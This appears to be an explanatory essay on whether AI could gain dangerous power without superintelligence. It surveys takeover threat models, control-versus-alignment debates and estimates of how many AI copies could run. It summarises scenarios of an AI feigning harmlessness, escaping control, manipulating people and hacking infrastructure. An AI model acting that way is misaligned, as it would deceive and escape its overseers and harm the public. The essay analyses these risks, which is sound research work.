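# Can an AI gain dangerous practical power over the world without being superintelligent?

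## What do capability, power and superintelligence mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work for which people need intelligence, such as planning, writing software or recognising a face. Worry about controlling such systems is nearly as old as the field. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Nine years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a machine that acts so fast, and whose actions are so hard to undo, that nobody has the information to step in before it finishes. Unlike Turing's machines, which take control because they are cleverer than people, such a machine need not be clever at all. Critch and Krueger (2020) quote both passages in *AI Research Considerations for Human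 Existential Safety (ARCHES)*.

Most later writing followed Turing. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, reduces the usual argument to two steps: an AI could become superintelligent, meaning roughly far cleverer than people at nearly everything, and a superintelligence could take over the world. Even if the second step is right, an AI might not need superintelligence to do great harm. Strong skill in a single field might be enough, as might sheer numbers, or control of accounts and machinery that people had handed over. Whether an AI would want power is a separate dispute, which need not be settled to work out how much power it could gain.

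### From narrow skill to superintelligence

Narrow competence is strong skill in one field without matching skill elsewhere. Two systems that have it are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Human-level AI does most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a slightly lower bar for "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which it defines as performing like the median person on most cognitive tasks. The report adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many of those tasks, because current models are. "Human-level" therefore describes a rough average of very uneven skills.

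The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the debate, defined a superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields range from social skill and wisdom to creative work in science. The book's definition, as quoted by Wikipedia, is similar. Both definitions require breadth, so the chess program Fritz does not qualify, however well it plays.

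Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only much faster, so the outside world would seem slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that no other animal can. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, illustrates the three forms with a baker, who could make a cake faster, make more cakes or make better ones.

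The forms of superintelligence suit different kinds of work. Someone who worked at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps more when a job can be divided into parts. Bostrom also holds that each form could eventually build the others, so all three can indirectly accomplish the same tasks.

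To count as superintelligent in the DeepMind report, a system must reliably outperform a hypothetical organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It must also finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten. The technology is limited because people with unlimited tools and time could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a test under which an AI is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the result. They set it aside, partly because people would still have to direct such a system towards results they found worthwhile.

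The answer to this report's question depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. An AI that beat every individual scientist and strategist by a wide margin, yet lost to a research institute of ten thousand, would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but not by DeepMind's. DeepMind's definition is more useful for a question about power, because an AI would have to overcome states, armies and companies. Under that definition, an AI could be very capable without being superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues place even an AI that worked at expert level in every field at once somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

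Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances running in parallel, and Bostrom's collective superintelligence doesn't require any member to be brilliant. A large enough group of human-level AIs could therefore count as superintelligent even if none of its members would alone. An argument over whether such a group is dangerous "without superintelligence" can easily become an argument about terminology. Stating separately what one copy can do and what the group can do helps avoid this.

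Genewein and colleagues say that an AI that met DeepMind's standard for superintelligence would still be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the mathematics of computation would limit it. For example, no known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

### Capability and power

A capability is something a system can do when given a task and the means to attempt it. Power is how far a system can change the world in a chosen direction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distinguish the two. Testing a system on its own can measure its capabilities but not its power, because power also depends on circumstances outside the system.

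*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two senses of "power". Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, which both money and a technology with many uses provide. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do.

Power-to and power-over can each grow without the other. If a researcher develops a cure for cancer and becomes rich, both the researcher and the patients who recover can do more than before, but nobody has come under anyone's command. If a program that approves or refuses building permits is given a second city to administer, it has power over twice as many applicants, who must redraw their plans to suit it, although it still can't do anything except approve and refuse permits.

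Bales uses the distinction to argue that people won't necessarily lose power just because AI systems gain it. One party's gain is another's loss when the power is illegitimate power-over, which by definition involves subjecting someone. But according to the usual arguments, AI systems will gain power-to, which one party can gain without another losing power. Even power-over need not disempower anybody. For example, a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good.

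The longer argument survives. An AI might take money or land from people, or claim scarce resources before they do. It might use its new capacities to control people. It might also change the world to suit its own projects, leaving less room for human ones. Bales distinguishes three possible losses: domination, which is illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people can no longer obtain food, shelter and other things needed for a decent life; and disenfranchisement, where humanity as a whole loses its influence over the course of civilisation. The worry about AI takeover is mostly about disenfranchisement.

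Bales gives a reason to doubt that more capability always means more danger of an AI gaining power over people. A weak AI cannot gain such power, and a vastly capable one may have little reason to, since it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from human resistance. Power over people would then be most attractive to systems in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. Bales leaves open whether the zone exists, because any system able to control people on a large scale might already be capable enough not to need them. A system that did not need people could still do great damage by changing the world around them. Overall, Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting that remains speculative.

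### Skill, numbers, access and opponents

An AI system's practical power depends on how skilled it is, how many copies of it are running, what access they have and how strong their opponents are. Access means the accounts, money, machines, permissions and human helpers through which a system can act.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a more detailed list for AI systems that act on their own. Besides capability and access, it includes autonomy (how far a system may proceed without approval), persistence (how long it keeps running and remembering) and strategic competence (how well it copes with others who react to it). They count weak safeguards separately. Their formula combining these factors has no scale or weights, so it works as a checklist and cannot produce an estimate. A system doesn't need to be high on every factor to have large consequences.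 A narrow skill can have them when it works through a powerful interface, and a single action can matter without a long campaign.

Of these, access is the easiest for people to control. A system that only has permission to read a database cannot change the records, however clever it is. But a system can also have access through people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system that only produces text still has influence if people rely on its recommendations.

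How dangerous an AI's skill is depends on how skilled its opponents are. Sotala gives the example of biological weapons, where the level of skill that poses a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. Better vaccines would raise that level even if the AI stayed the same.

A program can have far more power than a more skilled one. Suppose one program is the best chess player in the world, and another runs the electricity grid for a region of five million people. The grid program can do nothing else, and it runs the grid rather badly, with demand forecasts that a good engineer would improve on. The chess program would do better on any test of skill, but all it does is print moves. Making it stronger only improves the moves, and running a million copies only produces more of them. The grid program can open circuit breakers and shut down power stations, so one bad command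 could cut off electricity to all five million people.

The grid program's power can change even if its skill stays the same. If copies of it run twenty such regions, one shared fault can black out a hundred million people on the same evening. If an engineer must approve every command, the program can influence the grid only through its recommendations. With engineers posted at the breakers to operate manual switches, the blackout may last ten minutes.

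The program's power is also limited in kind. It can do damage by cutting the current, but it cannot keep the engineers out once they arrive. To do that, it would have to predict their actions, hide from them or bargain with them, and it can do none of these.

### Catastrophe, foothold and takeover

Damage that people can repair, however terrible, differs from a loss of control that they cannot reverse. People often confuse the two when they argue about AI risk, so it helps to define the levels separately.

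Sotala defines a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with at least ten million deaths. The definition does not depend on what happens to the AI.

An AI has a foothold when it can keep running and acting for a long time against the wishes of the people responsible for it, using resources they cannot easily take away, but does not rule anyone. Sotala describes a system whose only aim in breaking with its creators is to be able to act more freely and resist takeover attempts by stronger AIs. Copying makes a foothold plausible. Deleting an AI's files is far easier than killing a person, as the forum essay *How dangerous is human-level AI?* observes, but an AI that can copy itself is much less fragile.

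A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems control humanity's future and people cannot win that control back. It need not kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki note that large, healthy populations could permanently lose their influence, and that survivors of a disaster with an extraordinary death toll could still have a workable way to recover. Their practical rule is therefore that evidence of severe harm does not count as evidence of permanence. Anyone who claims that an AI could take over has to explain why every later attempt to stop it or rebuild would fail.

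Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead, in technology or anything else, large enough for "complete world domination". Sotala found the term too demanding as a test of danger, because an AI that destroyed civilisation and was itself destroyed in the process would never have held a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala therefore introduced the "major strategic advantage", a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society".

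Neither definition mentions intelligence. A decisive advantage requires superiority over everyone who might resist, for as long as they keep resisting. Superintelligence is one possible source of that superiority, but an AI that had only the abilities needed for a takeover, and was mediocre at everything else, would also be enough. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and mainly discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter behind Sotala's 2018 summary, argues that they could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to full superintelligence. That is a claim about what is conceivable. Evidence is needed to determine how much skill a takeover would require in each field, and Sotala acknowledges that the answer depends heavily on context.

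A major advantage requires much less. An AI has to get past the world's defences in only one area, perhaps only once, and it need not survive. In Sotala's clearest example, which involves no AI, a person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. The danger comes from access to the weapons, so the example shows that catastrophic power does not require superhuman skill. It does not show how an AI would get that authority. Catastrophes and takeovers can also be connected, because a large catastrophe could weaken institutions and long-term planning and so make a later, worse failure more likely.

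Critch and Krueger describe the top of the scale differently. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It must also be impossible for any group of people alive at the time to stop or reverse the transformation, even if all its members suddenly agreed that they should. An AI that kept going only because governments disagreed about what to do would therefore not be prepotent, though it might affect people in the same way.

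The term "prepotent" is loose in other ways. It applies to technologies as well as single systems, and a technology can become prepotent after people have started using it. A prepotent AI or technology doesn't need a plan, a goal or a wish to rule. Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence because an AI could threaten human existence without having all the competencies in Bostrom's definition. They suggest three abilities, any one of which might be enough.

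- Technological autonomy: outdoing the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at independent research. This asks for nearly as much as DeepMind's definition of superintelligence does, though only in science and engineering.
- Replication speed: copying itself and using up resources faster than civilisation can respond. Critch and Krueger compare a virus that kills a large animal. The virus is not more intelligent than the animal and only has to overcome its immune system.
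- Social acumen: persuading or manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. Their precedent is the Holocaust, which they trace in large part to one man's words at a time of political unrest.

The virus comparison goes furthest towards separating power from intelligence, but it is only an analogy. A virus finds what it needs inside the cells it attacks, but a self-copying AI would need chips and electricity, which people make and can withhold. Hitler, the example of social acumen, had more than skill with words, since he also had a party, then a state, then an army. Both examples show that something without superhuman general intelligence can overwhelm something much larger than itself, though in each case it had a lot of help from its surroundings.

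### How uneven the best models are

AI models don't sit at a single point on the scale from narrow competence to superintelligence, because they can be strong at some tasks and weak at others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The paper contrasts failures on such questions with AI's recent part in computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow.

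The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, where a model passes a group only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers.

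These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already defeated at least one model. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions in each group right, though nobody tested whether they would do so four times in a row. More tellingly, the types of question that people found harder tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models' weakest areas included counting objects and reading text in images, which people find easy.

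How much such lapses limit an AI's power depends on the job. A program that runs a power grid has to be right nearly every time, but one that looks for a way into a computer network can often fail and try again. Kelly and colleagues' figures for repeated attempts are quite different from their figures for consistency. When allowed four tries at each variant, the five best models got at least one answer right in every group.

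## Does power come from intelligence?

The usual argument that a superintelligent AI would be powerful compares humans with other apes. According to this argument, humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests because humans are more intelligent. If an AI surpassed humans in intelligence by just as much, it would decide what happened to humans.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, traces human power to intelligence. Fairly small changes in the size and organisation of our ancestors' brains led to a great leap in cognitive ability. Humans could then think abstractly, share complex thoughts and build up knowledge over generations far better than any other species. With that knowledge they made better tools, spread far beyond the African savanna, and eventually took up farming and industry. If small changes in the brain led to all this, a machine that surpassed people in general intelligence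 might become extremely powerful. Bostrom compares the position humans would then be in to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

The forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the analogy "pretty compelling" but then questions it. It cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who used the analogy to argue against the AI researcher François Chollet.

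Humans are the only species whose intelligence has brought it great power, so nobody can check how much extra power comes with a given amount of extra intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis observes in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that brains grew much more before humans appeared than they did in the final step, and that the earlier growth brought no comparable power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to us as we are to mice, but Davis asks what would follow if it were to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Davis also doubts that speed matters much, because a machine that runs ten times slower can do all the same things if people wait ten times as long.

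The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answers in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that saving time is what would make an AI dangerous. AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. MIRI admits that thinking speed would matter less if a discovery first required building a huge particle accelerator. It also points out that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful.

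To show what such a lead would mean, MIRI imagines sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted. That person could conceivably become dominant in wealth and power. But they need not be cleverer than the people of the eleventh century, because their whole advantage comes from the knowledge and technology they bring.

### Culture and tools

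The writer David Chapman's main objection to the chimpanzee argument is that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. The increase in human power since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from better brains.

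Chapman's claim about early humans goes too far. Stone Age humans spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees never did, as one participant points out in the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the powers of AI. Another participant replies that fire, clothing and varied stone tools were enough for humans to spread that far, and that neither intelligence nor adaptability explains the enormous growth of human abilities over the last 20,000 years.

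Bostrom's own figures on economic growth support the second participant. In early prehistory, humanity took about a million years to increase production enough to feed another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes, even though the human brain has hardly changed since 5000 BC.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a similar point about science in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They argue that the crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes is that Newton lived later and had more discoveries to build on. They think humans' ability to pass on knowledge may matter more than the gap in intelligence between one human and one chimpanzee.

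This doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, which already includes a role for culture. Better brains made better cultural transmission possible, and culture gave humans the rest of their power. The disagreement is about what further intelligence would add once a species can accumulate knowledge.

Barak and Edelman expect greater intelligence to add less power than Bostrom does, and they draw a parallel with computing. Very simple machines can run only some programs, but above a certain threshold a machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Its resources then limit it more than the complexity of its parts. They suggest that humans crossed a similar threshold, and that since language developed, no individual's intelligence has limited what humanity can achieve. An AI that ruled people as people rule chimpanzees would have to cross a second threshold, which they see no strong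 reason to expect.

The parallel is weaker than it looks, because two machines that can run the same programs may differ so much in speed that a calculation taking one of them a second would take the other a century. So MIRI's point about speed still holds, even if there is no second threshold.

*Superintelligence 8* also questions whether cultural transmission improved because of general intelligence. It might have improved because of more specific abilities, such as using symbols or sharing intentions with others. If so, better ways of storing and communicating information could bring great power without much extra intelligence. AI systems have some advantages of this kind. Developers train them on a large part of what humanity has written down, so they don't have to rediscover it. MIRI notes that Bostrom's list of possible machine advantages includes easy copying and shared memory. If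 human power came from culture, a large group of AI systems with average intelligence and excellent communication might become powerful too.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Chapman also complains that writers on AI risk take it for granted that superintelligence would bring superpowers, and rarely examine which ones or how. Bostrom does at least offer a list. It has six "cognitive superpowers" that would be useful to an AI trying to take control of the world:

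- Intelligence amplification, with which the AI makes itself more intelligent.
- Strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation, for winning support, steering people's decisions and persuading them to let it out of their control.
- Hacking, for stealing money, computers and infrastructure, and for escaping human control.
- Technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance systems or space transport.
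- Economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

*Superintelligence 8* explains that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that hacked better than any person wouldn't qualify if the world's security engineers, working together, could keep it out.

An AI would not need all six superpowers at the start. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that becomes better and better at improving itself, until it does most of that work and develops whatever superpowers it still lacks. It then makes a long-term plan while pretending to be harmless, escapes if it has to, and finally acts in the open. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggests that an AI could also start with superhuman social skills and persuade human researchers to improve it. An AI that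 was good at hacking or business could pay researchers to do this.

Money may be a less reliable source of power than this suggests. Another participant imagines an AI that only trades shares, but does it well enough to make trillions of dollars for its owners. Someone replies that the world would permanently close the stock markets before it let a single trader become that dominant. Governments may not act that quickly, but a fortune in shares is only worth something while courts, banks and other traders recognise it, and skill at trading doesn't give an AI any way to make them do so.

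Barak and Edelman object to the list for a different reason. They expect AI to become very good at hacking, technology research and economic work, but these are the skills of engineers, scientists and middle managers, who don't usually run companies or countries. If progress in AI depends mainly on larger computers, they doubt that self-improvement would make an AI enormously powerful, because it would need more hardware and could do little by rewriting its software. On social manipulation, they point out that people are much cleverer than dogs but can't easily persuade a dog to give up its bone. On strategising, they think the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate long-term plans to work.

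The point about engineers is true of those who follow orders, but a hacker who steals money or takes over a power station gains power without anyone appointing them. Barak and Edelman's argument about leadership is stronger, because a leader needs other people to accept their decisions.

### Who holds power among people

Barak and Edelman support their view of leadership with data from Sweden. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues studied Swedish men in elite occupations, using their scores on cognitive tests they took when they enlisted in the army. The table gives each group's average score, in standard deviations above the mean, and its average annual earnings.

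| Occupation | Cognitive score | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

The people who ran Sweden's companies and towns were not its highest scorers. The chief executives of large firms earned three times as much as the doctors but had lower scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chief executive of a large firm scored higher than about 80% of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%.

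The same figures also show some connection between intelligence and power. All the leaders scored above average, and the chief executives' scores rose with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85. Intelligence may help people reach larger jobs, or something else, such as education or family background, may lead to both higher scores and larger jobs.

The doctors' higher scores do not show that extra intelligence would be useless in running a company. Medical schools select students for academic ability, and many people who could lead a firm would rather practise medicine. Earnings are also a poor measure of power, since a mayor can decide things that a much richer person can't. The army's test measured what young men could do on paper, which may leave out much of the skill that a leader uses.

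We can learn even less from the data about a superintelligence, because every man in the sample had an intelligence within the normal human range. If a zoologist found that the cleverest chimpanzee in a troop was seldom its leader, we would learn something useful about chimpanzees, but we couldn't infer from it what humans can do to them.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together, which is why the cleverest people often have little of it. Donald Trump, for instance, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and the government gives its president great authority. If skill with abstract ideas brought power, Patel argues, physicists would run the world. Defining intelligence as the ability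 to achieve one's goals would connect it to power, but it would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and their work helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects companies run by AI to outcompete everyone else in ordinary business, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outwitting humanity. A reader commenting on Patel's essay adds that one AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and that thousands of copies could cooperate without the rivalries of a human organisation.

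### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, and they base their approach to safety on the difference between capability and power. They think intelligence is too poorly defined to measure on a single scale, especially across species, and that the effects of AI depend on power, or "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than on intelligence. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools.

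According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the danger is that growing capabilities give AI systems more and more power until people lose control of them. It makes no difference whether the capabilities are humanlike or superhuman. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, which leaves two ways to prevent the loss of control: stopping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, or trying to ensure that powerful systems never act against human interests. The second approach relies on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. People who fear superintelligence usually favour this approach because they doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into limiting power.

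Alignment is unreliable against misuse because a model often lacks the context to determine what its work is for. A persuasive email may be part of an advertising campaign or a fraud, and the model that writes it has access only to the email. Spam filters and secure accounts protect people in either case, and they would also help against an AI acting on its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI should be compared with people who use AI, and that it will rarely be far ahead of such people outside fields like chess, where speed is decisive. They even predict that AI will not forecast political events much better than trained people. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

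Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give important work only to systems that have proved reliable at less important work. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. Once a system is in use, its operators can restrict its permissions to what the task requires, monitor it and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking.

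Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI, where states may hand over dangerous equipment to keep up with a rival. They concede that a company could become so large that its failures would be catastrophic. For example, an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device might destroy data on a huge scale. They treat this as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a long critique by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, includes a defense of the idea of superintelligence. It compares intelligence to size, which is also hard to define because it could mean height, weight or volume. A very long, thin snake is neither clearly larger nor clearly smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer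 than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the claim that "superintelligence" has no clear meaning. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would be powerful, and the AI Futures Project is itself unsure how much the disagreement over the word matters.

The AI Futures Project has a more serious objection to relying on control. It agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, but expects control to fail against much more capable systems. Ordinary computer security works because most attackers have limited resources and cannot overturn the legal order that protects their victims. A good password is enough against them, but not against a determined intelligence service like Israel's Mossad. Someone facing an enemy like that has to make sure their own agents are loyal, which for AI means alignment.

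The critique also disputes that AI systems must prove reliable before they are given access. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. Its owners briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. One chatbot is weak evidence about what hospitals or power stations would do, but it shows that the least cautious organisations may give systems access before they are reliable.

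Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that the critique mostly did not address their argument, because it treated human ability as a matter of biology. They include the tools people use, so better AI can make people more capable too. Better AI helps only if people can trust the AI they use. If their assistants are copies of the system they are trying to control, better assistants may not strengthen their position.

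In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also restate why they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence or end human control. They argue that many limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The words in brackets make this partly a recommendation. A rule that no AI may move money without a signature is external to the AI, but a company can drop the rule whenever it becomes inconvenient. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

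### Is superintelligence sufficient, or necessary?

If power comes mostly from tools, numbers and institutions, superintelligence may not be enough to gain it. It may not be necessary either, since a much less intelligent system that had all three could do a great deal.

The second conclusion needs more support than the first. A car needs both an engine and fuel, so the engine is necessary even though it isn't sufficient. Power over humanity might likewise require both institutions and superhuman intelligence. Superintelligence is unnecessary only if other advantages can make up for the lack of it.

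History suggests that people can often gain power without greater intelligence. Human power grew enormously while human brains stayed much the same, and people of unremarkable intelligence have commanded nuclear arsenals. However, those who gained power through better tools usually used them on nature, or on people who had nothing similar. A human-level AI would face opponents who were as clever as it was and already had armies, laws and AI systems of their own. It would need some other advantage over them, such as the number of copies of it, which is the basis of an argument by the writer Holden Karnofsky about human-level AI.

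According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom thinks that superintelligence is not strictly necessary. He thinks a patient and careful agent with human intelligence, or with great strength in a few narrow fields, could take over much of the reachable universe if it had no opponents. An AI on Earth would not meet that condition, because it would have billions of opponents.

A group of human-level AIs with resources like Mossad's would be just as hard to keep out as Mossad. Mossad employs human beings, and it can defeat ordinary security because it has a state's money, staff and legal protection. The AI Futures Project's own comparison with Mossad therefore counts against its view that people can control AI close to human level and that the main danger lies in systems far beyond that.

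Narayanan and Kapoor clearly accept that capability is not sufficient for power. Their view also implies that an AI need not be superhuman to gain dangerous power, because they say it makes no difference whether a dangerous system is superhuman. They remain optimistic because they expect people to withhold power from AI, so their case depends on how companies and governments actually behave. Davis, who doubts that intelligence automatically brings power, recommends a precaution that fits both claims, which is to control power grids and nuclear weapons only with conventional programs whose behaviour people understand very well.

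## Could many human-level AIs do together what one could not?

Anyone who has built a human-level AI can run as many copies of it as they have computers for. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued from this that AIs no cleverer than skilled people could kill, enslave or confine all of humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He assumed that they would want to.

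Karnofsky compares the AIs to a large and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation but can act only through the internet. Such people would alarm us even if none of them was a genius, and Karnofsky thinks the same number of AIs without bodies should too.

### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Training an AI model, which means adjusting it repeatedly on huge amounts of data, takes far more computing than running one copy of the finished model. When training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run copies. The number of copies that can run for a year is the computing used in training divided by the computing one copy uses in a year.

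Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that a copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so a copy uses about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. This is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the American armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

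Both assumptions come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky chose figures that fit an early arrival, around 2036. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. Raising that figure alone to her central estimate would reduce the population to 30 million. But Karnofsky notes that using her central assumptions throughout would give a larger population, because the computing needed for training would rise by even more than the computing needed to run each copy.

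Karnofsky treats 300 million copies as a starting point. AIs with the skills of scientists, engineers and traders could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. He argues that running only a few AIs would not remove the danger, because the computers would still exist and one AI that broke into enough of them could copy itself.

### How many AIs could run now?

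The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computing each copy needs, that much could run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the staff of one very large company. Karnofsky's population is 2,000 times larger. But Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in under five years.

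Karnofsky had to guess the running cost of a system that did not exist. In October 2025 Epoch AI started from a real model instead and estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Using figures for OpenAI's chips and its users' messages, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It converted this into human working days in two ways:

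- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By this measure, GPT-5 did the work of 80 million people.
- On software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for an hour of human work. By this measure, it did the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

Epoch AI combined the two and estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. If each worker instead needed as much computing as a human brain is thought to do, there would be only about 100,000.

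The estimate of 7 million is far above 160,000 for two reasons. First, OpenAI's chips for running models could do about seven times the computing in a year that was used to train Grok 4. Second, each AI worker in Epoch AI's estimate uses only about a sixth of the computing Karnofsky assumes for each copy, partly because it works eight hours a day while Karnofsky's copies run continuously.

A newer estimate by Jason Li, in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is that the memory shipped with AI chips worldwide through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser.) No single developer has all those chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and a developer with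 that share could run roughly 3 million to 26 million of the advanced agents.

| Estimate | Computers | AIs running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Enough to train the first human-level AI in a year | 300 million |
| Karnofsky's method, with Grok 4 | Enough to train Grok 4 in a year | 160,000 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | All AI chips shipped through 2027 | 33–171 million |

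The lower three rows count AIs that cannot yet replace a person. Epoch AI's digital workers can do only the tasks that current models can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models, including the top-ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee.

### Reasoning, price and speed

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This improves the answer but uses more tokens, so the same computers can support fewer AI workers. An hour's work at human thinking speed comes to about 30,000 tokens, but GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many. That is why Epoch AI's second measure gives far fewer workers than its first.

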